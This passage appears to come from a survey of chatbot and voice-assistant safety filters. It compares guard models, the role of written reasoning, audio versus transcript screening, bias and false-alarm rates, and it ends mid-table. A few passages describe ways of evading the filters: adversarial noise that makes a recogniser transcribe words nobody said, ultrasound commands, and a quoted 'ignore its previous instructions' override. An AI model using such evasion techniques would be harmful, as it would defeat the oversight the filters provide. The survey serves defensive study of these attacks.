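Labels can be wrong, and reasonable people also disagree about borderline messages. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on the operator's policy. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a loose mode, which counts controversial messages as safe, and a strict mode, which counts them as unsafe. On users' text messages, the 4-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 84.3% in loose mode and 76.4% in strict mode. On chatbots' replies, strict mode did better.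 The eight-point gap on users' messages comes entirely from how controversial messages are counted, and it is larger than the gaps between most of the better guard models in the same comparison.

### Filters that take the operator's rules as input

Operators have good reasons to decide for themselves which messages to allow. Suppose the phone company forbids all questions about unlocking phones, then decides to allow them from customers who say they own the phone. It would have to collect new labelled examples and retrain an ordinary classifier, but it could update a filter that takes the policy as input by editing a sentence.

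OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models of this type that anyone can download, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The operator supplies a written policy and the text to check, which may be a user's message, a reply or a whole conversation. The model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could write a policy to find posts about cheating.

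OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool on many policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it for reaching the same judgements as human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to apply a policy, so that it could also apply policies it had not seen in training. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with a strict policy and adjusts its wording as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

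OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the more flexible gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy is most useful when the rules change often or examples are scarce. A company with a stable policy and plenty of examples may be better off training a classifier.

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, also needs its own rules. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of romantic content, which may be fine in a product for adults but not in one for children. The paper's model, Roblox Guard 1.0, takes a taxonomy (a list of forbidden categories with definitions) along with the message and any reply. The researchers trained it on about 384,000 examples from several sources and kept each source's own categories, so that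 it would learn to work with different taxonomies.

The model appeared to perform very well on a test set based on Roblox's 25 categories, which include soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms. Its F1 was 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

However, when Nandwana and colleagues left their synthetic examples out of the training data, the model's F1 on this test fell to 20.3%. They had generated those examples from a document containing Roblox's policy categories. The high score therefore depends heavily on training with Roblox's rules, and is little evidence of how well the model would follow rules that were new to it. The model also did well on several public benchmarks outside its training data, including an F1 of 79.1% on the Vicuna messages, but those benchmarks mostly cover harms such as abuse and violence, which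 also appear in its training data.

Changing the input is therefore easy, but the operator still has to check that the verdicts change as intended. The phone company could keep a few hundred labelled messages, including some about unlocking phones, and run them through the filter after every edit. It should also keep old versions of its policy, so that if the share of flagged messages doubles in April, it can check whether the increase came from its users or from a policy edit. Hartmann and colleagues warn that operators may track policy texts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked Perspective's versions.

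The table compares the inputs, outputs and rule changes for the systems discussed so far.

| System | What goes in | What comes out | How to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | A comment | A score for toxicity and for related attributes, such as insult and threat | Jigsaw retrains the model |
| Llama Guard | A message or reply, with a list of risk categories | A verdict based on those categories | Edit the list, though the model trained on a fixed set |
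| GLiGuard | A message, a reply or both, with a list of tasks and labels | A verdict for each task | Choose among the supported tasks, or retrain |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | A user's message | A verdict and a policy category | Generate new examples and retrain |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | A message, any reply and a taxonomy | Violation or no violation | Edit the taxonomy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Any text and a written policy | Reasoning and a conclusion | Edit the policy |

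### Should the filter reason before it decides?

Gpt-oss-safeguard generates step-by-step reasoning before each verdict, while GLiGuard gives a verdict without it. Such reasoning helps language models with mathematics, so it might also help them with difficult safety judgements. But it takes time, which matters because the filter may have to check every message.

Liu and colleagues argue for reasoning because they expect it to make verdicts more accurate, give people an explanation they can check, and help with harms that fit none of the model's existing categories.

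The guard model GuardReasoner was trained in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o wrote reasoning that led to the correct label for each of about 127,000 labelled examples, and GuardReasoner learned to produce both the reasoning and the label. GuardReasoner then answered the same questions several times. In the second stage, it was trained to prefer the correct answers on questions it had sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with extra weight on the hardest ones.

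The largest GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% F1 across three tasks: detecting harmful messages, harmful replies and refusals. Llama Guard 3, which is the same size, averaged 63.3%. The two models differ in training data as well as in whether they reason, so Liu and colleagues also trained versions of GuardReasoner without reasoning. At 1 billion parameters, adding reasoning raised average F1 from 74.7% to 81.0%.

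Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a similar comparison on the same dataset and found no benefit from reasoning. Na trained one version of each model to write GuardReasoner's reasoning before the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. The figures below are averages over three training runs and the same three tasks.

| Base model | Parameters | F1 with written reasoning | F1 with verdict only |
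|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (decoder) | 1.24 billion | 81.35% | 81.42% |
| T5 (encoder and decoder) | 220 million | 72.97% | 80.02% |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | 395 million | not applicable | 82.90% |

The difference for Llama 3.2 is far too small to mean anything. Reasoning made T5 much worse, but Na treats that result as secondary because T5 may have particular trouble writing long answers. The ModernBERT version, called LeanGuard, did best, which shows that a small filter without reasoning can match larger ones that use it on these tests. ModernBERT is a newer kind of model than the others, so its lead does not show that encoders are better in general. The published 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had both stages of training, scored 82.05% in Na's test.

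Liu and colleagues found a six-point gain from reasoning, while Na found none. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues trained their versions without reasoning poorly. Their 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning had an average F1 of only 67.5%, lower than the 74.7% of the 1-billion-parameter one, yet it reached 78.9% when they trained it on just one of the four datasets. More data and a larger model should not normally make a filter so much worse. Na's version of the small model without reasoning reached 81.42%, which left little room for reasoning to improve it.

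Na estimates from a formula, not a timed test, that LeanGuard uses roughly a hundredth of the computation that the reasoning model does. The formula assumes that the reasoning model processes the entire message again for each of the hundred or more tokens it writes. In practice, software usually stores earlier results to avoid this, so the real difference is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues timed their models on one graphics processor. At 1 billion parameters, reasoning raised the average output from 19 to 254 tokens and roughly tripled the time per message, from 8.4 to 26.6 milliseconds.

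Shorter reasoning would take less computation. Zhu and colleagues trained a successor to GuardReasoner with a penalty for long answers, which applied only when its verdicts were correct. The smaller version's average answer fell from 278 to 177 tokens, and its F1 on users' messages rose from 85.3% to 86.2%. On text alone, it was still just behind Qwen3Guard's loose mode.

Na also argues that the reasoning often justifies a verdict the model has already reached. When Na had the model write its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict differed from the original in about 5% of cases. Na also trained a simple classifier to estimate the verdict from the model's internal state. The classifier's confidence that a text was harmful was about the same early in the reasoning as at the end.

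This is suggestive, but a stable verdict does not prove that the reasoning was useless, because reasoning that reliably led to the right answer would also give the same verdict each time. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and measured how likely it was to call the message unsafe. In some cases, this probability changed a great deal. For one harmless message, it rose from 9% to 99%, so the reasoning turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

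Confident mistakes are a serious problem for a filter that must rarely block harmless messages. Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GuardReasoner's examples and tested it on nine safety benchmarks. Reasoning improved the model's overall accuracy, but with reasoning it flagged 15.3% of harmless texts at the normal threshold. When they raised the threshold until the model flagged no more than 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

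This happened because, after reasoning, nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. If a harmless message and a harmful one both score 0.99, no threshold can separate them. Without reasoning, the model gave more of the doubtful cases a middling score, so raising the threshold removed false alarms while missing fewer harmful texts. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

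The argument from explanations is stronger in some ways. A moderator can read GuardReasoner's reasoning and see, for example, that it mistook a quotation for a threat. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel cases where the model disagreed with the benchmarks, and showed them its prediction and explanation. After the relabeling, the largest GuardReasoner's average F1 on users' messages rose from 81.1% to 89.9%. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the annotators rechecked only cases that had counted as the model's errors, so its score could hardly fall. Fluent explanations may also have persuaded them to agree with the model. If Na is right that the verdict often comes before the reasoning, an explanation can sound sensible without describing what produced the verdict. Na suggests generating explanations only when someone asks for them.

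Liu and colleagues' main evidence that GuardReasoner can recognize new kinds of harm is an example in which it named a category outside Llama Guard 3's fixed list. Na did not test this ability. LeanGuard has a fixed set of outputs and can't take a new policy, so its results apply to filters whose rules stay the same.

Na also cautions that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, because most of their questions need only one judgement, such as whether a request is harmful. Reasoning might help more with a policy that has several conditions. Under the phone company's new rule, for example, the filter has to check whether the question is about unlocking a phone, whether the customer claims to own it, and whether anything else in the message contradicts that claim.

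Roblox's test set gives some evidence on whether reasoning helps with harder benchmarks, because its detailed categories are hard for most guard models. When Nandwana and colleagues removed written reasoning from Roblox Guard's training data, F1 rose from 79.6% to 82.3% on this test set but fell from 85.7% to 81.8% on HarmBench. So reasoning does not always help on a harder benchmark. However, the experiment changed only the training examples, and the model's answers in their speed test were about 20 tokens long, too short for much reasoning. A better test would compare the same model's verdicts with and without reasoning on a policy it had never trained on.

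Operators can use different models for different messages. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the topic, and Safety Reasoner then examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The small classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner never receives the content they miss. If the first filter catches 95% of harmful messages and the second confirms 90% of those, the two together catch only 85.5%.

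## How is speech screened, and what does tone of voice add?

The filters described so far all take text, but a voice assistant receives audio. Its developer can transcribe the audio and use a text filter, or train a model to classify the audio directly. Audio carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice, and several experiments have found that using audio improves screening. However, some of the improvement seems to come from avoiding transcription errors, and little of the evidence concerns people talking to chatbots.

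### From a recording to a verdict

*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a small audio classifier built by the voice AI company Emvo. Like a speech recogniser, it first divides the recording into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in 80 frequency bands in each. An encoder then turns these measurements into vectors, much as a text encoder does with tokens. VoiceSHIELD's encoder comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and produces 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of audio.

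From here the two designs differ. In a transcript pipeline, a decoder uses the vectors to write out the words, one token at a time, and a text classifier or guard model then judges the transcript. VoiceSHIELD instead averages the vectors:

h = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) / T

Here e₁ is the vector for the first time step and T is the number of steps. A small network turns the average, h, into a probability that the recording is malicious, and the developer applies a threshold. Whisper's decoder can transcribe the recording at the same time, but the classification does not depend on the transcript.

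Averaging is fast, but it dilutes short events. A half-second threat in a 30-second recording accounts for only 25 of the 1,500 vectors, although each vector also contains some information about the rest of the recording.

### Two ways a transcript can mislead

Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "Tell Sam I'll be waiting outside when he finishes work." This is probably an offer of a lift if the user's voice is warm, but it may be a threat if the voice is slow and menacing. The transcript is identical, so a text classifier gives it the same score both times, say 0.03, and passes it. An audio classifier can use differences in pitch, loudness and pace, and might give the warm version 0.05 and the menacing one 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, it would flag only the menacing version. That flag could still be wrong, because Sam may be a friend who enjoys this sort of joke.

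The transcript may also contain the wrong words. Many Americans pronounce "ants" and "aunts" alike. If a user asks, "What's the quickest way to poison ants?" and the recogniser writes "aunts", the filter may block a question about pest control. Most recognisers would probably write "ants" here, because they use the surrounding words to choose between words that sound the same. But for the same reason, they could also turn a question about poisoning aunts into one about ants, which the filter would let through. Direct classification does not solve this problem, because the two questions sound the same in a recording.

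### Why a quarter of a second matters

Ranjan and colleagues estimate that transcription takes 180 to 220 milliseconds and that text moderation adds 50 to 100. These add up to 230 to 320 milliseconds, though the paper gives the total as 250 to 320.

Hardly anyone would notice this delay in a text chat. In spoken conversation, people often start to answer within a fraction of a second, and a longer pause can sound like hesitation or a lost connection. The user may start talking again just as the reply begins. The delay can also add to the time the main model needs, and the filter often has to wait for the end of the sentence, since the last word may decide what the user is asking.

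VoiceSHIELD's times depend heavily on the hardware:

| Hardware | Verdict only | Verdict and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Fast graphics card (RTX 4090) | 45–60 ms | 180–220 ms |
| Mid-range graphics card (RTX A4000) | 90–120 ms | 280–350 ms |
| Laptop processor (Apple M2 Pro) | 250–300 ms | 600–700 ms |

How much time direct classification saves also depends on whether the assistant's main model takes text or audio. If it takes text, the assistant needs a transcript anyway, so screening adds only the 50 to 100 milliseconds for text moderation. The saving is larger if the main model takes audio and only the filter needs a transcript.

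VoiceSHIELD was also very accurate in its developers' test, flagging 293 of 300 malicious recordings (97.7% recall) and only 1 of 647 safe ones (a 0.15% false-positive rate). But "malicious" here mostly meant attempts to manipulate a voice assistant, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Many of these are recognizable from their wording alone, and Ranjan and colleagues do not report how a transcript pipeline did on the same recordings, so the result is little evidence that tone helps. Voice actors also made the recordings in studios. Four of the seven missed attacks had significant background noise, which is common in kitchens and cars.

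### Early tests: mostly about the words

*DeToxy* (Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs on English speech from existing collections. Three annotators judged each clip using both the recording and the transcript. The researchers then assembled a test collection of 20,271 clips, a quarter of them toxic. The table gives macro-F1 on the clips held out for testing. The text classifiers were trained on human transcripts from the same collection.

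| Input to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Human transcripts | 93.4% |
| Audio, with the encoder retrained for toxicity | 87.7% |
| Automatic transcripts, best of three recognisers | 74.4% |
| Audio, with the encoder left unchanged | 45.7% |

Classifiers did much better with audio than with automatic transcripts, but better still with human transcripts, even without the tone of voice. The speech recognisers were poor by today's standards, with average word error rates between 27% and 43%, so audio seems to have beaten the automatic transcripts largely because those transcripts were bad.

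Two years later, Abu Nada, Latif and Qadir (2023), in *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language*, trained a single audio model to detect toxicity and also to transcribe speech, which was meant to help it learn more about the content. The model reached an average macro-F1 of 90.3%. The researchers also compressed it to about a fifteenth of its size so that it could run on a small device without sending recordings elsewhere, but one of the compression methods lowered accuracy by 8%.

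*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to 30 languages, with 20,000 clips each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of the others. Annotators marked whether a clip was toxic and, if so, whether this was due to particular words or to something else: an aggressively raised voice, an aggressive tone or a threat, possibly veiled. The guidelines' example of a veiled threat is "it would be a shame if something happened to your family".

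This time transcripts did better than audio in English. The MuTox classifier had an AUC of 0.63 with audio and 0.75 with transcripts. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across all 30 languages, the averages were almost equal, at 0.79 with audio and 0.80 with transcripts. In Dutch, audio did better, at 0.87 against 0.76.

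Better transcription probably explains part of the change since DeToxy, because Costa-jussà and colleagues used a newer recogniser, a large version of Whisper. They also trained only a small classifier on top of an existing encoder. That may have limited the audio version's performance, since leaving the encoder unchanged had ruined the audio results in DeToxy.

MuTox could not fully test the value of tone either. The researchers used text filters to find clips likely to be toxic, so a clip with harmless words and a threatening voice was unlikely to be included. They acknowledge that this may have biased the collection towards toxicity in the wording.

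### When only the voice is toxic

A dataset published in May 2026 addresses this gap. Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content*, labelled 32,561 English clips by where the toxicity comes from:

| Source of toxicity | Clips |
|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 |
| Voice only | 6,728 |
| Both | 2,551 |
| Neither | 16,329 |

The researchers took 19,745 clips from existing speech collections and generated the other 12,816. For the generated clips, GPT-4o wrote emotionally charged sentences that were harmless as text, and a speech generator read them aloud in the voices of characters chosen to sound toxic. Two experts checked every label.

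The ToxiAlert classifier takes only audio. One part predicts whether the words, the voice or both are toxic, and another predicts the type of toxicity. When only the voice was toxic, it identified the type correctly for 91.6% of sarcastic clips, 97.6% of clips meant to frighten and 98.1% of sexual clips. General audio models from OpenAI and Google did much worse on clips in which only the voice was toxic.

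These figures show that a model can learn to classify tone of voice when it has enough labelled training examples. They would probably be lower for real speech. Generated voices may have a recognisable sound, and if many of the voice-only clips are synthetic, ToxiAlert could do well partly by recognising the generator. ToxiAlert's architecture seems to matter less than its training data. When the researchers retrained the older DeToxy classifier on their clips, it separated toxic from safe ones with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 86.3% for ToxiAlert.

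ToxiAlert did worse on DeToxy's clips, which were not in its training data. It caught 80.9% of the toxic clips, while GPT-4o Audio caught 48.5%. But ToxiAlert's balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of toxic and harmless clips it classified correctly, was only 72.3%. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless clips, compared with about 10% for GPT-4o Audio, and a voice assistant that blocked a third of harmless messages would be unusable.

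The labels do not fit a chatbot well, either. Ba and colleagues designed them for places where people talk to each other, such as live streams and online games. Sarcasm can hurt another player, but a user who sarcastically tells a chatbot "Oh, brilliant answer" is only complaining about the answer.

### A test on real platform traffic

The best evidence from real recordings comes from TikTok. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, tested audio from videos and live streams, not from conversations with chatbots. The test set for sexual violations had about 45,500 samples, 12% of them positive, and the one for violence had 117,403, 8% of them positive. The samples came from three months of traffic in more than 100 languages, and at least three people labelled each one.

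The researchers compared a model given an automatic transcript with one given the audio instead. Both received the same contextual information about the video. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Input | Sexual violations | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
| Audio, main part of the model unchanged | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
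| Audio, whole model retrained | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

When the whole model was retrained, adding audio raised the score for sexual violations by 0.107, but for violence by only 0.021. The intervals for violence overlap so much that the gain may be due to chance. Ye and colleagues suggest that sexual violations more often depend on sounds other than words. This is plausible, since transcripts mostly leave out moaning.

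Replacing the transcript with audio accounted for less than half of the gain in detecting sexual violations, and retraining the whole model accounted for the rest. The researchers caution that their comparison does not separate the benefit of tone from that of avoiding transcription errors.

Another of their experiments suggests that good transcription is not enough for moderation. They trained two versions of the model with the same total budget. One was trained mainly on transcription, and the other was trained more on answering questions about the audio and on tasks such as identifying sounds. The first made fewer errors in a multilingual speech test, 20.3% against 29.9%, but scored lower for sexual violations, 0.459 against 0.565. Transcription errors are often irrelevant to moderation, and a model can transcribe every word correctly without identifying what the speaker means.

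These gains may not carry over to a voice assistant. A live stream can contain music, sound effects and several people, whereas a message to an assistant is usually one person asking for something. If someone asks aloud for help getting a grandmother's bank PIN, the problem is in the words rather than the tone of voice.

### Voices and background sounds

Besides tone, a transcript leaves out whether the speaker sounds like a child, whether the voice imitates a celebrity, and whether there are screams or gunshots in the background. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) therefore combines the two designs. A classifier checks the sound for such cues, a guard model checks a transcript, and written rules combine their scores.

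For example, a rule might block a recording if the score for a child's voice and the score for sexual content are both at least 0.5. This rule would not block a child asking about dinosaurs or an adult asking about sex. The operator can change the rule without retraining either model.

On spoken clips from Kang and colleagues' own benchmark, AudioGuard correctly identified both the voice cue and the type of content in 83.2% of cases, compared with 35.7% for Google's Gemini 3. But they designed the benchmark around these cues and kept only harmful clips that existing transcript filters had missed. On an outside collection of spoken safety tests, AudioGuard's lead was much smaller, at 91.3% to 90.0%. The large gap on the first benchmark is therefore mainly evidence that general models have trouble identifying voices, which matters only if the operator's rules depend on them.

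AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds to screen each clip, compared with 3.2 seconds for Gemini 3 and 2.5 seconds for GPT-Audio. The comparison is rough because AudioGuard ran on a local graphics card, while the other two times included sending the clip over the internet. Even a 1.4-second pause before every answer would be awkward.

### Does an angry voice mean a harmful message?

Speech emotion recognition estimates a speaker's emotion from a recording. The usual design resembles VoiceSHIELD's, except that the last layer gives a score for each emotion. Treating a high anger score as a warning sign relies on two doubtful assumptions: that the model recognises anger correctly, and that angry people are much more likely than others to send harmful messages.

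The training data are a major weakness of speech emotion recognition. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers in the field and found that four of the six most common datasets contain acted emotions. The most popular dataset, IEMOCAP, used in 41% of the papers, contains recordings of actors performing scripted and improvised scenes. Many papers cited better voice assistants and similar systems as their motivation, but none of the six datasets was made for that purpose.

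Wong and colleagues cite research showing that spontaneous emotion sounds different from acted emotion, and that people express themselves more subtly to chatbots than to other people. A model trained on acted anger may therefore miss a quietly furious customer. Labels also often come from listeners, so they record how a speaker sounded, which may not be what the speaker felt. Someone who naturally speaks loudly could regularly get a high anger score.

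A model trained on one set of speech recordings can perform poorly on another, even when both were made for similar purposes. Vo, Hoang and Do (2026), in *SETEAB*, trained small emotion recognisers on one dataset and tested them on another, using all twelve pairings of four datasets. The best model averaged 37.5% accuracy. When it was trained on IEMOCAP and tested on RAVDESS, both acted collections, its accuracy was 48.3%. Size alone did not help in this comparison, though larger models may do better. The best model had about half a million parameters, while the largest had about 95 million and averaged only 27.7%.

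Even if software could recognize emotion perfectly, inferring harm from anger would be as unreliable in speech as it is in text. A user who shouts "Call an ambulance!" may sound furious but needs help at once.

At least 5,658 of the 10,735 DeToxy clips labeled as negative in sentiment are not toxic, but we can't use this to estimate how often negative-sounding speech is harmless, because Ghosh and colleagues deliberately included many harmless negative clips so that a model could not rely on sentiment. A proper test would use real messages to a voice assistant and compare one group's labels for anger in the voice with another group's labels for harm in the request.

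Some research has blurred this distinction. Abu Nada and colleagues adapted IEMOCAP's emotion labels to create a second toxicity dataset. A good result on such data shows that a model can recognise the emotions the researchers counted as toxic, but not that those emotions indicate toxicity.

Like a polarity score, a tone classifier may be more useful for deciding when to offer an unhappy caller a human agent.

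### Accents, dialects and mentions of groups

*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that speech recognisers produce worse transcripts for speakers with some accents, and that quality can also differ by gender. When a text filter screens these transcripts, the errors add to any bias the filter has against the speaker's dialect. Speakers who are often transcribed wrongly may face more false alarms, and the filter may also miss more of their harmful requests.

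Error rates can differ greatly between languages. The speech model that Ye and colleagues built for TikTok had an error rate of 4.7% in Italian, 6.5% in English and 45.5% in Arabic. When nearly half the words are wrong, a text filter has little reliable text to classify.

Kang and colleagues convert their guard model's training texts into speech and back into text to prepare the model for typical recognition errors. They report that this helps. However, a speech generator may not reproduce the accents that cause the most errors.

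Classifying speech directly, without a transcript, may still be biased. Bell and colleagues note that speech encoders also treat speakers differently by accent, age and nationality. VoiceSHIELD's only false alarm was a recording with a non-native accent in which two people spoke at once. One case doesn't establish bias, but Ranjan and colleagues did not document which accents were in their training data, so readers can't tell whether it included enough speech with that accent.

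Bell and colleagues studied a different kind of bias, against speech that mentions a group such as women or Muslims. They relabelled 1,954 English and Spanish clips from MuTox and corrected the automatic transcripts, 21% of which contained mistakes. They then compared the MuTox classifier with and without the audio.

The classifier wrongly flagged harmless clips more often when they mentioned a group if it had only a transcript, and less often if it had audio. Mentions of Black or White people were exceptions, because they raised the false-positive rate in both versions compared with clips that mentioned no group. The increase was larger for mentions of White people, and audio made both increases smaller.

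Correcting the transcripts barely changed the false-positive rate for group mentions. The bias therefore seems to come from the classifier rather than transcription errors, at least in English and Spanish. This may not hold for languages with worse speech recognition.

It is less clear that audio caused the improvement. In the original MuTox tests, which set the threshold in a similar way, the audio version caught only 23% of toxic English clips, compared with 67% for the transcript version. A classifier that flags so few clips will also raise few false alarms. That alone may not explain why mentioning a group raised the false-positive rate in one version and lowered it in the other, but Bell and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their study as exploratory. Detoxify, which used only transcripts, also had a low false-positive rate that fell further when a clip mentioned a group.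 A better text classifier may therefore be another way to reduce this bias.

People could not settle every case by listening to the recording, either. In the first round, all three annotators agreed on only 66% of the clips. Even after discussion, they could not tell whether one speaker who swore at a group of people was joking. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and the annotators needed to know who was talking to whom.

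### What is known about current voice assistants

Speech-to-speech assistants take in audio and produce a spoken reply without needing a transcript in between. Companies have revealed little about how they screen these conversations. OpenAI says that its own classifiers assess audio, which could mean that they process the audio directly or that they work from a transcript. Ranjan and colleagues write that modern production systems use transcript pipelines, but they name no assistant that does. TikTok has put its audio model into production, but for moderating videos and live streams.

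The choice affects security as well as speed. If an assistant takes in audio but its filter checks a transcript, the two may interpret the same recording differently. Ranjan and colleagues describe attacks that add noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribes words nobody said, and others that hide commands in ultrasound, which microphones can pick up but people cannot hear. An attacker could look for a recording that delivers a harmful request to the main model but produces a harmless transcript. Checking a transcript of the assistant's spoken reply as well would catch some of these attacks, because a harmful answer usually contains harmful words even when the transcript of the question does not.

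## How accurate are the filters on real traffic?

Filters usually do worse on real traffic than on benchmarks. Harmful messages are rare in most products, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Filters also lose accuracy when users' writing differs from the training examples, and people disagree about how to label some messages.

### Why most flags can be wrong

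Suppose a company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, 5,000 (0.5%) of them harmful. The company is choosing between a broad filter, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and a narrow one, with 70% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,900 | 995 |
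| Precision | 18% | 78% |

More than four out of five of the broad filter's flags are wrong, because it flags 2% of the 995,000 harmless messages (19,900) and 90% of the 5,000 harmful ones (4,500). Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half of its flags to be right. The narrow filter raises few false alarms but lets through three times as many harmful messages as the broad filter.

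This problem doesn't show up on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages. On 1,000 of each, the broad filter flags 900 harmful messages and 20 harmless ones, for an F1 of 94%. The narrow filter flags 700 and 1, for an F1 of 82%, so the broad filter looks clearly better. On the million messages, where a much smaller share is harmful, the same broad filter has an F1 of 31% and the same narrow filter has an F1 of 74%.

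The share of harmful messages depends on the product. It was 7.1% in the messages that Lin and colleagues collected from a free demonstration site for Vicuna, and at that share the broad filter's precision would be 77%. But people trying out a free demonstration may well send harmful messages more often than a phone company's customers.

Accuracy on a balanced benchmark can be just as misleading. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave general language models the same set of about 1,400 items, about half of them harmful, drawn from seven benchmarks, and asked whether to flag each one. Google's Gemma 2 was right 82.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini 84.7%. But Gemma flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. At those rates, Gemma would flag about 271,000 harmless messages in the million, and GPT-4.1 mini about 57,000.

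Dedicated guard models would also produce mostly false alarms at these rates. The smaller version of HaloGuard averaged 90.5% recall with a false-positive rate of 4.3% in its developers' tests, so just under 10% of its flags on the million messages would be correct. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, singles out the guard model PolyGuard-8B for its low error rates on users' messages. It missed 9.6% of the harmful messages and flagged 9.1% of the harmless ones, so about 19 out of 20 flags would be wrong.

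These estimates may be too pessimistic. Benchmark makers deliberately include many harmless messages that are hard to classify, whereas most real users ask about things like recipes and train times. Still, few published results come near the narrow filter's figures. When Chegini and colleagues limited their guard model to a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the narrow filter's, it caught only 40.0% of harmful texts, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning.

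### From online comments to chatbot messages

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on what people write, though not directly on how common harm is. In an early example, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic Vicuna messages, and OpenAI's moderation service at the time caught 11.7%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the messages it flagged were toxic, so flagging messages at random would have been at least as precise.

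More training data did not solve the problem when it was unlike the messages being screened. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on six older toxicity datasets together, its F1 on the Vicuna messages was 42.7%. Its F1 was 51.6% when they trained it on just one of the six, a collection of abuse directed at conversational AI, and 72.1% when they trained it on other messages to Vicuna.

Guard models have since improved a great deal on this collection, also called ToxicChat. The table compares the two services from 2023 with newer filters. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested their own LLaDA-Guard, the Llama Guard models and Qwen3Guard in *Safety Reconstructed*. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ExpGuard in the paper *ExpGuard*, and the HaloGuard figure comes from *HaloGuard 1.0*.

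| Filter | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Perspective (as of 2023) | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service (as of 2023) | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 51.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (2025) | 68.9% |
| ExpGuard (2026) | 74.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard (2026) | 77.6% |
| HaloGuard 1.0, larger version (2026) | 84.5% |

HaloGuard's lead partly repeats what Lin and colleagues found, because HaloGuard's training data include the training half of ToxicChat. A company whose users write differently from those in ToxicChat should not expect the same advantage.

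Small differences in the table mean little because reported scores for the same model can vary widely. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 30.2% for ShieldGemma-27B on ToxicChat, while *HaloGuard 1.0* reports 72.9%. The two teams probably turned the model's output into a verdict in different ways.

Some of the remaining errors may also come from different definitions. ToxicChat's labels mark toxic messages, while many guard models are designed to detect harmful requests. HaloGuard's developers say it correctly gives an insult aimed at the chatbot a score near zero if the user isn't asking for anything harmful. A toxicity benchmark would count that score as a miss.

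ToxicChat is also getting old. It covers two weeks in spring 2023, is almost entirely in English and contains only the first message of each conversation. Today's users may paste in long documents or make a request over several messages, and ToxicChat cannot show how well a filter works in those cases.

### Requests that need specialist knowledge

A filter can also miss a harmful request because it does not recognise a technical term. Choi and colleagues give the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk.

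To test such cases, they collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful requests based on them. They generated harmless questions from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Three other language models then labelled the examples. The test set has 2,275 items, and some include a chatbot's reply as well as the user's message. The table gives F1 scores for the users' messages.

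| Filter | Finance | Medicine | Law | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 2.4% | 38.5% | 11.8% | 17.3% |
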